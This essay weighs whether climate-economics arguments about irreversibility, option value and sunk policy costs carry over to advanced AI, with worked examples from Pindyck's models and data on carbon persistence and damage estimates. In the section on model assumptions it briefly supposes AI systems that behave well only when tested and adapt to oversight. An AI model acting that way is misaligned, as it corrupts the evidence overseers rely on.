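# Where the climate irreversibility analogy fails for advanced AI

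## The climate argument about irreversibility and its use for AI

A step is irreversible when nobody can undo it later, or only with significant expense or delay. Environmental economists have argued since the 1970s about how irreversibility should change the timing of policy, at first over wild land and later over global warming. Some hold that lasting damage is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Others answer that a policy also uses up money and opportunities that can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. Both arguments now appear in debates about advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier, up to those that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. But the arguments come from work on forests, lakes and the atmosphere, and they rest on premises that may not hold for AI.

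### Option value and the 1974 papers

Both arguments depend on option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. For example, a traveller can buy a $100 train ticket with or without the right to a refund. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her meeting will be cancelled, so the right to a refund is worth about $20 to her, even though she will probably take the train. It is worth that much only because she will hear about the meeting before the train leaves. If she could only find out afterwards, the right would be worth nothing to her.

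Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this kind of reasoning to activities that damage the environment, and Claude Henry reached much the same result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The standard illustration is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, works through it with two periods and invented numbers. The owner knows what the farmland would earn but will only learn in the second period what the forest is worth. The standing forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be precious and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, and clearing it in the second period yields 140 either way. If she waits, she can keep a precious forest or clear an ordinary one, so she ends up with 320 or 140. If she commits at the outset to keeping the forest for good,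 she ends up with 320 or 60. If she clears it at the outset, she cannot get the 320 even if she later learns that the forest was precious.

Conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the average return from clearing the forest now with the average return from keeping it for good. It leaves out the option of waiting and deciding later with better information, so it undervalues the standing forest. Arrow and Fisher concluded that, in certain important cases, an efficient policy will restrict the damaging activity more than the averages suggest. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since an owner who cares only about average returns has the same reason to wait. Economists have argued at length about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews that dispute.

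Environmental economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning in their field. A closely related concept in finance is the real option, the value to a firm of postponing an investment that it could not recover. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines the relation between the two, and the differences are mostly technical. The OECD chapter points out that uncertainty and irreversibility are not enough to give waiting this extra value, because the decision maker must also expect to learn something. If time will not reduce the uncertainty, delay gains nothing. People tend to drop this condition when they repeat the argument, though it matters more than the technical differences.

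### Carbon dioxide and sunk costs

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) extends the argument from the forest case, where the irreversible step is something a person does, to pollution, where it is a government's failure to act. Its example is a lake that fills up with nutrients from waste water. If the authorities control the discharge and then learn that the lake was never near a point of lasting damage, the pollution can resume. If they do nothing and the lake passes that point, later controls may not bring the trout back, because a less desirable species may have taken their place. Controlling the discharge now preserves the choice between resuming the pollution and keeping the trout, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to do it.

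Carbon dioxide looks like a good candidate for this argument because it is a stock pollutant, one whose harm depends on the accumulated amount and not on this year's emissions. Noise is the opposite case: it ends when the machine stops. Each year's carbon emissions add to a stock in the atmosphere, and only a small share of that stock, the decay rate, disappears each year without further action. A government that stops all emissions tomorrow still lives with what earlier decades put there. (The same arithmetic has a side that suits the patient. One year's emissions are small next to the whole stock, so a short delay for the sake of learning adds little.)

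People who stop controlling pollution cannot recover the money they spent on the treatment plant, a cost the lake argument leaves out. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, made this objection central to the climate question. Power companies that burn coal may have to install scrubbers, and other firms may have to scrap working machines and buy more efficient ones. If warming then proves mild, or cheap to live with, society has wasted that money. The two kinds of irreversibility, Pindyck writes, "work in opposite directions". Damage irreversibility, harm that stays once done, favours restricting early. Policy irreversibility, the costs of a restriction that nobody can recover if it proves needless, favours waiting to restrict. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that ignores both makes two errors that partly cancel.

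I think it is easy to underrate how much this reply takes away from the 1974 argument.

Irreversibility alone does not settle whether to act now or wait. The answer depends on how long the damage lasts, how much of the policy's cost is sunk, and how soon better information arrives. In Pindyck's example, a slower decay rate is enough to change the answer from "wait" to "act now". For the climate, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text on computational methods, reports that the irreversibility of damage typically outweighs that of policy costs under realistic assumptions, which supports a carbon tax soon. It cites only two works for this. Even if that conclusion is right, it depends on facts about carbon, above all that the gas stays in the air for centuries, and applying it to another subject requires finding the corresponding facts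 there.

### The same two arguments about AI

Applied to AI, the argument for acting early is that nobody can undo deployment, so society should go slowly. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that have built their teaching around large language models. It may be impossible to roll back the use of these models, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, the best pace of adoption can be very slow. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* argues that if the technology proves riskier than people imagined, changing course is easier before many industries depend on it. This is damage irreversibility, as in the climate argument, but what accumulates is dependence on AI rather than greenhouse gas.

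Opponents of early restrictions argue that nobody can recover lost progress, so governments should not rush to restrict. The main loss they cite is the benefits people miss when a technology is delayed, limited or never used, which differs in kind from the money spent on Pindyck's scrubbers. A treatment that arrives five years late does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Opponents of a pause often ask whether people should have held back the Industrial Revolution to preserve their options, as a general rule of delaying large changes would have required. Defenders of caution reply that people in 1800 could not have done much with the extra time, whereas researchers can study AI while they wait. They also reply that the good overall outcome of industrialisation does not show that caution would have been a mistake beforehand. The first reply is stronger because it relates to the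 condition about learning.

Calling a loss irreversible does very little to settle the argument, because each side can say it about the loss it wants to emphasize. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea remains poorly defined and that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* more usefully treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and how far they could reverse it if they tried. The post adds that delay usually reduces the benefits and can miss a window of opportunity, so it makes sense only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will have become more worthwhile.

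Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face a small version of the problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a firm that can deploy now and tie itself to today's systems, or wait and keep its options but learn nothing about how AI works in its own organisation. It can also pay a limited sum for a pilot, which gives it that knowledge without the full commitment. Governments, too, may be able to learn some of what they want to know about AI only by using it, in which case waiting teaches them less than it taught the owner of the forest. The paper also repeats a warning from the management literature that postponing a decision preserves an option only if the right to act later is credible. This applies to a government that puts off restricting AI, which keeps that option only if it will still be able to impose restrictions later.

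### The comparison with climate, and the distrust of analogies

Writers on AI risk have compared it with climate change for years, mostly for political reasons. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from around the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, gives the fullest list of parallels. Greenhouse gases and rising AI capability each lead to many different harms. Many parties contribute to both problems, so governments will have to act together. The most obvious remedies are very burdensome, but better technology can make them less so. A solar panel in 1975, for example, cost about 400 times what it costs now. Most of the harms also have no safe threshold. The essay draws lessons about patience, messaging and building organisations.

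The essay also acknowledges differences between the two cases. No instrument measures AI risk as thermometers measure warming. AI will probably move faster than climate change, and its worst case, human extinction, allows no recovery. One difference makes AI safety easier, because the essay calls its dollar cost trivial next to the trillions that a new energy system requires. That is true of laboratory budgets, but the essay mentions only in passing the loss of beneficial applications, which is most of the sacrifice for anyone worried about policy irreversibility.

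In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren sees the closest similarity between AI and climate change in the idea of a point of no return, and compares runaway self-improvement of AI systems to climate tipping points. She also suspects that both problems now lack political will more than technical fixes, but notes that the effects of transformative AI are less well understood than those of climate change.

 

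*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on world politics, pairs the two subjects because both involve uncertainty that nobody can reduce to known odds. But it also quotes a remark by the climate scientist Kate Marvel that weakens the comparison. She says she knows which physical laws every air molecule must obey, and that there is no equivalent for human beings. Climate forecasts also depend on human behaviour, but they are built on physics, and forecasts about AI have much less of a foundation of that kind.

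Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, distrusts nearly all analogies for AI, including those his allies like. He complains that people present analogies as illustrations but then use them as arguments, which gives audiences the impression that there is a specific model of AI behind them when there is none. He also objects that people choose analogies for effect. Someone who compares training an AI system to raising a chimpanzee, which may one day attack its keeper, could equally have chosen a golden retriever. Barnett would use analogies only to explain concepts and otherwise argue from the details of the systems themselves. One reply is that the systems in dispute do not exist yet, so a "straightforward extrapolation" from present ones is also a comparison, but with unstated premises.

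This criticism is weaker against the analogy with climate economics than against the one with chimpanzees. Climate economics offers a model with explicit assumptions, and one can check whether each assumption holds for AI.

### Wrong numbers or wrong structure

An analogy of this kind can fail in two ways. In the first, the model still fits but the numbers differ. Harm from AI might fade faster than carbon dioxide or never fade, and a restriction might waste more or less than a scrubber does. The same reasoning then applies, but the new values may reverse its conclusion.

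The structure of the climate argument may also not fit AI, and changing the numbers would not fix that. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives with time or from separate research, regardless of pollution policy. If people learn about AI mainly by deploying it, that assumption is false, and a restriction slows down the learning that was supposed to justify it. Pindyck assumes that emissions follow a fixed course until a policy changes them, which does not hold for an AI system that adapts to oversight. He also assumes that one decision maker weighs the costs and benefits for everyone, which does not hold when rival governments make the decisions. Structural failures matter more than wrong numbers because people who miss them keep calculating precise results from a model that does not apply.

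Five differences between the two subjects could produce one kind of failure or the other:

- Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and estimate how fast it disappears, while nobody has a comparable gauge for the harms of AI or for how long they last.
- Carbon dioxide does not react to the people who study it, whereas AI systems, and the people who misuse them, may change their behaviour in response to tests and restrictions.
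- A country that cuts emissions alone mostly suffers from free riding, as others enjoy the benefit without paying, but a country or company that holds back on AI alone may also lose its place in a race, a contest in which each party gains by being first.
- Emissions build up over decades, while a new AI capability can spread within months, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published for anyone to run and change.
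- Clean energy can replace much of what fossil fuels provide, whereas a restriction on AI may cost the world benefits that have no substitute and whose size economists cannot agree on.

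## Theorems and two-period models: what holds whatever the subject

Any of these five differences could undermine the climate argument, but it depends more on some premises than on others. We can see which premises matter most by using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Pindyck built one around an unnamed pollutant that accumulates, with numbers he chose for illustration. In his model, a government can end all emissions now, at a cost it can never recover, or wait ten years and decide then, when it will know more about the harm.

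### Now, never, or in ten years

Emissions run at 300,000 tons a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Each ton in the stock currently does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the government will learn whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of harm a year from then on, and the two are equally likely. Ending emissions costs $2 billion. The discount rate is 4%, so a dollar of cost or harm ten years away counts as 67 cents today.

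Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares ending emissions now with never ending them. A ton emitted today does $20 of harm in its first year, and the harm falls by about 2% a year after that. Discounted at 4% a year, its lifetime harm is $20 ÷ 0.06, or $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of harm. If emissions never end, the present value of the harm is $100 million ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 billion. Spending $2 billion to end them now leaves a gain of $0.5 billion, so it looks as if the government should act now.

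But the government could also wait until year ten. Ending emissions will then be worth the money if each ton does more than $16 of harm a year, so the government would end them if the harm is $30 but not if it is $10. Waiting delays the $2 billion expense and leaves an even chance of never spending it, which saves $1.330 billion in present value. Ten more years of emissions do $0.824 billion of harm. If the harm proves mild, emissions then continue permanently, which adds $0.419 billion after allowing for the even odds. The total harm from waiting is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

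Pindyck then halves the decay rate to 1%. The saving from delay stays at $1.330 billion, but each ton now lasts longer, which raises the harm from waiting to $1.492 billion. Acting now is therefore better by $0.162 billion. In his equations, the harm from waiting equals $0.0746 billion divided by the sum of the discount rate and the decay rate. The harm equals the saving when that sum is 5.6%, so the answer changes at a decay rate of about 1.6% a year. At that rate, half of any year's emissions are still in the stock after 43 years.

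| Decay rate per year | Time for half to disappear | Acting now compared with never acting | Acting now compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | gains $1.33bn | now wins by $0.33bn |
| 1% | 69 years | gains $1.00bn | now wins by $0.16bn |
| 1.6% | 43 years | gains $0.68bn | about equal |
| 2% | 35 years | gains $0.50bn | waiting wins by $0.09bn |
| 4% | 17 years | loses $0.13bn | waiting wins by $0.40bn |

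Pindyck himself worked out the comparison with waiting for the 1% and 2% rows, and the other rows follow from his equations. He says 2% is too high for greenhouse gases, where he puts the consensus nearer 0.5%, and too low for acid in lakes. If every other number stays the same, the government should therefore act at once on a gas like carbon dioxide and wait on acid in lakes.

Cutting the decay rate from 2% to 1% has exactly the same effect on the choice as keeping it at 2% and raising every figure for yearly harm by a fifth. In this example, a longer-lasting pollutant does more harm, and that is the only reason to act sooner. The example doesn't include the idea from the forest case that a lasting step rules out a later choice. Someone who says that AI's harms will last is therefore making a claim about their size, and has to weigh it against the costs like any other such claim. A small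 change in cost would also change the result. If the policy cost $1.87 billion instead of $2 billion, the government should act now even at a decay rate of 2%.

### The good news principle

Pindyck next makes the annual harm per ton more uncertain without changing the average. It will turn out to be either $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30. Although the bad outcome is now worse, the advantage of waiting grows from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. When the decay rate is 1%, waiting is still better by $0.341 billion.

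This is because the bad outcome leads to the same policy either way. If each ton proves very harmful, a government that waited will end emissions in year ten, and a government that acted early will be glad it did. The two differ only by ten years of emissions. Nobody knows the outcome while those emissions are happening, so they count at the average harm, which greater uncertainty does not change. If the harm proves mild, however, the government that acted early has wasted $2 billion and the one that waited has not. Greater uncertainty makes the mild outcome milder, so the early spending achieves even less. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle", because only the outcome that is good news for society affects the value of waiting. He adapted it from Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle" for business investment.

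In Pindyck's model, uncertainty by itself favours waiting, which counts against the common argument that deep uncertainty about AI justifies early restriction. The result depends on two conditions, and both matter for AI. The first is that the average stays fixed. If the bad outcome worsens from $30 to $50 while the good one stays at $10, the average rises, and the same equations favour acting now by about $0.2 billion. The result is therefore no reason to ignore a newly discovered danger. The second condition is that a government that waits and gets bad news can still end emissions at the old price, with only ten years of extra pollution. This condition fails if a catastrophe arrives before the news or if nobody can stop it afterwards.

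The same reason to wait applies when information never stops arriving. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) lets the harm per ton wander randomly from year to year and asks how bad it must get before a government should act. The benefits of acting must be a certain multiple of the cost, and that multiple depends on how much the harm fluctuates. With a 4% discount rate and no upward trend, it is 2 when the yearly fluctuation is 20% and about 3.7 when it is 40%. The multiple does not depend on how quickly the pollutant decays. A pollutant that never decays reaches the threshold sooner because each ton does more harm, but the formula makes no further adjustment for the options lost to its permanence.

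### Restrictions that a government can lift or limit

The calculation so far assumes that none of the $2 billion can be recovered once spent. Pindyck also considers a policy that the government can cancel in year ten, recovering part of the cost. If it can recover 90%, acting now beats waiting by $0.098 billion, with the decay rate at its original 2%. By his equations, restricting early and relaxing later beats waiting when the government can recover more than about three quarters of the cost. A requirement to test AI models before release might meet that threshold, since most of the spending would stop if a government repealed it. A long ban on a medical use of AI probably would not, because most of the loss would be missed treatment. Pindyck himself doubts that environmental policies are easy to reverse, because political obstacles make them hard to adopt and hard to change afterwards.

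A government may also be able to impose a partial restriction. Suppose the first tons are cheaper to eliminate than the last. With one set of costs, the best immediate policy cuts emissions by about a third, but waiting is still better by $0.068 billion, because in year ten the government can choose a deep cut or almost none. If the first tons are much cheaper still, acting now is better by $0.076 billion. This version allows only one cut, now or later. Allowing a small cut now and a larger one after more evidence would presumably make early action look better, at least where the first measures are cheap.

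### When better information calls for restraint

Examples can show that the prospect of better information may raise or lower the best first choice, but determining when it does each requires a general result. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives the basic one, for a person who chooses something now, learns more, and then chooses again. The direction depends on how much one more unit of the first choice adds to or subtracts from later welfare, given what the person will believe by then.

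Suppose the forest owner in the OECD example thinks her forest is equally likely to be worth 320 or 60, and cleared land is worth 140. If she will never learn more, the forest is worth 190 on average, so clearing it costs her 50. If she will learn the truth, clearing now costs her 180 if the forest is worth 320 and nothing if it is worth 60, since she would then have cleared it anyway. The prospect of information therefore raises the average cost of clearing from 50 to 90, so she should be slower to clear. In Epstein's terms, the value of an extra cleared acre is a concave function of her beliefs. Its graph bends downwards, so spreading her beliefs towards the extremes lowers its average. Where the graph bends upwards, better information calls for more of the first-period choice.

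In many problems, nobody can tell which way the curve bends without solving the whole model. Narain and colleagues discuss one of Epstein's own examples, a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price is a reason to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they cannot. Epstein took this as evidence that learning does not always favour flexibility. Narain and colleagues reply that when workers are poor substitutes, buying more machines is the flexible choice, because it gives the firm a wider range of possible output. I find their reply persuasive. It implies that "keep options open" cannot guide AI policy until someone has established which policy leaves more options, since a society that has built few AI systems may also have fewer means of defending itself against other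 people's.

### A limit matters only if someone would want to cross it

Two papers from the 1990s showed why the 1974 argument is not enough in the climate case, even though greenhouse gases seem to meet its conditions because nobody can take back last year's emissions. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed damage irreversibility against policy irreversibility. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem cannot settle the question.

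Both papers treat irreversibility as a limit on later choices, namely that emissions cannot fall below zero. A society that emits too much this decade can make up for it by emitting less in the next. Its earlier emissions restrict it only if the news is so bad that it would want to remove carbon dioxide from the air and cannot. If that is never going to happen, the limit has no effect on today's decision, however long the gas lasts. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, report that the irreversibility of damage proved irrelevant in Kolstad's simulation of the greenhouse effect, so only the sunk cost of abatement mattered. Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today.

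This is the most useful of the general results for AI because it can be turned into a precise question. If bad news came, would it be enough to stop deploying new systems, or would people want to recall those already in use or copied? Recall is the AI equivalent of negative emissions. For a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, stopping new deployment is probably enough. For an open-weight model that helps people make weapons, it clearly is not, and the inability to recall the model would restrict society from the day of release. So the effect that Kolstad found irrelevant for carbon could be strong for some kinds of AI, which would favour restricting them early.

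### Prudence and risk aversion

Even where no limit ever restricts anyone, the prospect of learning more about a risk has two opposing effects on how much people should consume now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find this in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, where they study when that prospect should make people consume less. In their model, a product is free to consume but may prove toxic. The harm depends on accumulated consumption, and scientists will later learn how severe it is.

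Better knowledge makes people richer on average in the future, because they can consume freely if the product is safe and cut back if it isn't. Expecting to be richer gives them less reason to cut back now. But better knowledge also makes their future consumption more variable, since it will depend on what they learn. Prudent people, whom economists define as those who save more when future income becomes riskier, respond by consuming less now. The prospect of learning reduces consumption today only if absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, is more than twice absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility of consumption and primes denote derivatives.

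For the utility functions economists use most, which have constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c at consumption c. The condition P > 2A then becomes γ < 1. It is unclear whether real people satisfy it, since Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In their numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information lowers the best first-period consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody can reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ = 2 and no such limit, better information increases first-period consumption. When γ = 1, the two effects cancel. Many early climate models assumed that value, and Gollier and colleagues suggest this as one reason why those models found that learning made little difference.

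Narain and colleagues think this result makes the case for caution look weaker than it is. They argue that the condition guarantees restraint, but that restraint can still be right where the condition fails. This is compatible with Gollier and colleagues' claim that the condition is necessary, which means that without it some improvement in information will call for more consumption. Narain and colleagues also simulated a saver whose preferences separate aversion to risk from unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, and only the unwillingness to shift consumption reversed the usual effect. On both accounts, the direction of policy depends on a feature of human preferences that is unrelated to forests, carbon or AI. Gollier and Treich conclude in a later survey that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis because of these other effects.

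### Both irreversibilities at once

Most of these papers give full weight to only one kind of irreversibility. Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (2009) combines both kinds in one model calibrated to the climate. In the model, emissions cannot fall below zero, and accumulated pollution can be reduced once, to any chosen level, at a sunk cost per ton. That cost, $27.28 per ton, comes from the 2007 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy. At this cost, the economy should pollute less than it would if both irreversibilities were ignored. If the cost falls to about $10, it should pollute more, because pollution emitted now is less of a commitment when it can be removed cheaply later.

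Earlier work by Kolstad, Pindyck and others had found the opposite, favouring more pollution than ordinary analysis recommends. Pommeret and Prieur say this is because only the sunk cost of policy had a practical effect in those papers. Their own result rests on a single calibration, with uncertainty set about as high as the model would allow, so it doesn't settle the matter for the climate. It does show that the effect of a higher "policy cost" depends on which cost is meant. A higher cost of stopping, as in Pindyck's example, favours waiting, while a higher cost of cleaning up afterwards, as in Pommeret and Prieur's model, favours restraint at the start. People who argue about "the cost of restrictions" on AI without saying which of the two they mean can get the direction of the effect wrong.

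Sunk costs also mean that signs of greater danger do not always justify stricter rules right away. Dijkstra and van Soest model firms that must decide whether to buy cleaner equipment before anyone knows how harmful their emissions are. If the expected harm rises, the later emissions tax should rise too. But if the firms are similar enough, today's tax may have to fall, because firms that foresee a high tax will otherwise buy too much equipment too soon.

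Whatever the subject, irreversibility alone does not determine which way policy should go. We also need to estimate how large the loss is and how likely anyone is to want the step undone.

### What the models take for granted

Nearly all the models assume a single decision maker, an option that stays open during the wait, honest information that arrives whatever the decision maker does, a known decay rate, and costs and damages measured on one scale. Pindyck's example is simple enough to show what happens when each assumption fails.

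In Pindyck's example, the government can still end emissions in year ten for $2 billion. But it might have lost the power to do so by then, because too many industries depend on the product or because a rival has made restriction impossible. In that case, it could not act on bad news. With Pindyck's numbers, a 15% chance of losing that power is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

The information must also be reliable. If the evidence in year ten is wrong about one time in ten, waiting again loses its advantage, since the government will sometimes leave a dangerous pollutant alone. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that some parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence to promote their own interests. An AI system that behaves well only when someone is testing it would also make the evidence unreliable. Poor evidence makes waiting less useful, so the government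 returns to the ordinary comparison of averages. That comparison happens to favour restriction in this example, but it will not always do so.

In Pindyck's model, the government learns the truth in year ten even if it has ended all emissions. The policy it could cancel for a 90% refund beat waiting by $0.098 billion only because the government would learn whether to cancel. If ending emissions also ended the learning, the government would never have grounds to cancel, and waiting would be better by the original $0.087 billion. Economists who model AI have had to decide how much people learn from using it, and their policies differ depending on what they assume.

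Uncertainty about the decay rate strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose a harm is equally likely to be permanent or to fade by 5% a year, and we can't find out which in time. If the harm were certain to fade at the average rate of 2.5% a year, waiting would be much better. With the rate uncertain, acting now is slightly better, because the possibility of permanent harm raises the expected total harm by more than the possibility of quick recovery lowers it. This matters for AI because nobody has measured a decay rate there.

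A single decision maker counts every benefit of its policy. But a country that pays the full $2 billion and receives only a tenth of the benefit, $0.25 billion, will refuse, even though the world as a whole would profit. Gollier and Treich (2003) give a similar explanation for why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or for a global pollution problem.

The premise people notice least is that all gains and losses can be measured on one scale. Pindyck measures everything in dollars, and Gollier and colleagues measure the harm from their toxic product in units of lost consumption. In Pindyck's example, the choice between acting now and waiting depends on a margin of less than 5% of the policy's cost. Applying the method to AI requires putting deaths, lost medical progress and perhaps human extinction on the same scale, and reasonable people's figures for these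 differ by far more than that margin.

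## Measured persistence and damage: carbon dioxide against AI harms

In Pindyck's example, the choice between acting and waiting depended on how fast the pollutant disappears and how much harm it does each year. Scientists know how fast carbon dioxide disappears within fairly narrow limits, but economists' estimates of its yearly harm differ several-fold. Nobody has a figure for how fast the harms from advanced AI would fade or how much damage they would do each year.

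### How long a tonne lasts

Scientists use models to estimate how long carbon dioxide stays in the air, because no one can track a tonne of it for a thousand years. *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (Joos, Roth and colleagues, 2013) compared fifteen models, ranging from a few equations to full simulations of the atmosphere and ocean. The modellers held the air at its 2010 concentration, added 100 billion tonnes of carbon all at once (about nine years of emissions at today's rate) and tracked how much stayed there. On average across the models, about 60% is still in the air after 20 years, 41% after a century and 25% after 1,000 years, when the models range from 16% to 34%. By then the ocean has absorbed most of the carbon that left the air. What is still in the air leaves only through slow reactions with sediment and rock, over many thousands of years.

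Pindyck gave his pollutant a single decay rate, but the rate for carbon dioxide keeps falling. On the curve that Joos and colleagues fitted, the amount of added gas left in the air shrinks by about 7% a year at the start, by 0.9% a year after two decades and by 0.2% a year after a century. Pindyck's 4% discount rate gives the early losses a lot of weight. If harm depended only on the amount of gas in the air, carbon dioxide would do as much discounted harm as a pollutant that decays at a steady 2.3% a year. That is faster than the 1.6% at which his answer changes, so waiting would be the better choice under his equations.

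But most of the harm comes from warming, which outlasts much of the gas. In the same models, the added carbon warms the world by 0.20 ± 0.12 °C within 20 years, and 0.14 ± 0.08 °C of that warming remains after 1,000 years. Discounted in the same way, this is equivalent to a harm that starts at its peak and fades by about 0.4% a year. Under Pindyck's equations, the best choice is then to act now. His costs were invented, so this result doesn't settle climate policy, but it does show that counting the gas instead of the warming can reverse the answer, even when the measurements are the same.

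The warming lasts because two slow processes nearly cancel after emissions stop. The ocean takes decades to warm, which pushes the surface temperature up, while the ocean and plants absorb carbon dioxide, which pushes it down. *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026) fits a simple model to ten larger ones and estimates each effect at about 0.2 °C over the first 50 years.

Modellers test this by cutting emissions to zero in their models. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared models in which emissions stop after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29 °C, depending on the model, with an average close to zero. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, ran a more realistic version, with a century of emissions near the present rate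 and then none. Temperatures again stayed roughly level, changing about 30% less than in the older kind of experiment.

Scientists still disagree about warming in later centuries. *Cooling after net zero*, a conference abstract by Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025), projects that the warming will fall by about 40% over the centuries after emissions reach net zero. Even if that took only 200 years, the warming would fade by about a quarter of 1% a year, far below the rate at which Pindyck's answer changes.

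Sanderson and colleagues also simulated removing carbon from the air until cumulative net emissions were back to zero. The models ended between 0.7 °C cooler and 0.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. It is therefore physically possible to undo most of the warming, though not exactly, but the cost of removing that much carbon makes it irreversible in practice. Climate scientists can say roughly what the equivalent of a recall would achieve, even though nobody can yet carry one out on that scale.

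Because the warming from carbon dioxide barely fades, it depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates 1.65 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. That is about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* estimates that people emitted 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1850 to 2019, give or take 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1.08 °C, close to the IPCC's best estimate of 1.07 °C for the warming people had caused by the 2010s. The match is partly luck, because other greenhouse gases added warming and particles in the air offset a similar amount. But the relationship is solid enough to support a rule in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* that holding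 warming at any level requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions to at least net zero.

### Putting a price on a degree

A damage function, a formula that turns a physical change such as warming into an economic loss, has much weaker support. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe the one in DICE-2023, the latest version of Nordhaus's model. With T as the warming in degrees since the eighteenth century, the share of world output lost each year is

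0.003467 × T²

so the world loses 3.12% of output at 3 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C. The 3.12% has three parts. Published damage studies supply 1.62 points, and one study of tipping points supplies another 1.0. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last 0.5 on their own judgement, to allow for uncertainty and for effects that nobody has reliably quantified. They note that the underlying studies generally leave out the loss of species, extreme events and social unrest. They also warn against relying on the formula at high temperatures, because they calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4 °C.

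In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Pindyck argued that modellers make up their damage functions without theory or data, and that we can learn nothing from the results about the chance of a catastrophe. This seems right about 6 °C, where the 12.5% comes from extending a curve beyond its evidence. It is too harsh about 2 or 3 °C, for which economists have studies of crops, deaths and output, although those studies disagree. The damage coefficient in DICE almost doubled between the 2016 and 2023 versions, mostly because Barrage and Nordhaus added studies and raised their allowance for what the studies omit.

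Other methods give far larger losses. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) studied how economies fare after unusually warm years worldwide, whereas most earlier studies compared each country's output with its own temperature. They argue that global heat brings more of the extreme weather that does the damage. In the first version of their paper, 1 °C of extra warming lowers world output by 12%, while in DICE, going from 1 °C to 2 °C lowers it by about 1%. Their approach has a weakness, since the world has only one temperature record. This gives them few independent observations, and they must separate the effect of heat from everything else that happened in the same years.

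The disagreement also affects estimates of the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at about $190, with a range from $120 if future harm is discounted at 2.5% a year to $340 at 1.5%. The first version of Bilal and Känzig's paper gives $1,056. In Pindyck's example, raising every figure for yearly harm by 7% is enough to change the answer from waiting to acting now, so a dispute over a factor of five matters far more than the remaining uncertainty about persistence.

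One prominent estimate has since been withdrawn. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, predicted in *Nature* that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Central banks used the study widely, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). Critics then found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the projected loss fell into line with earlier research, while the published figure for 2100 had been about three times as high. PIK, the researchers' institute in Potsdam, confirms in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that they retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version.

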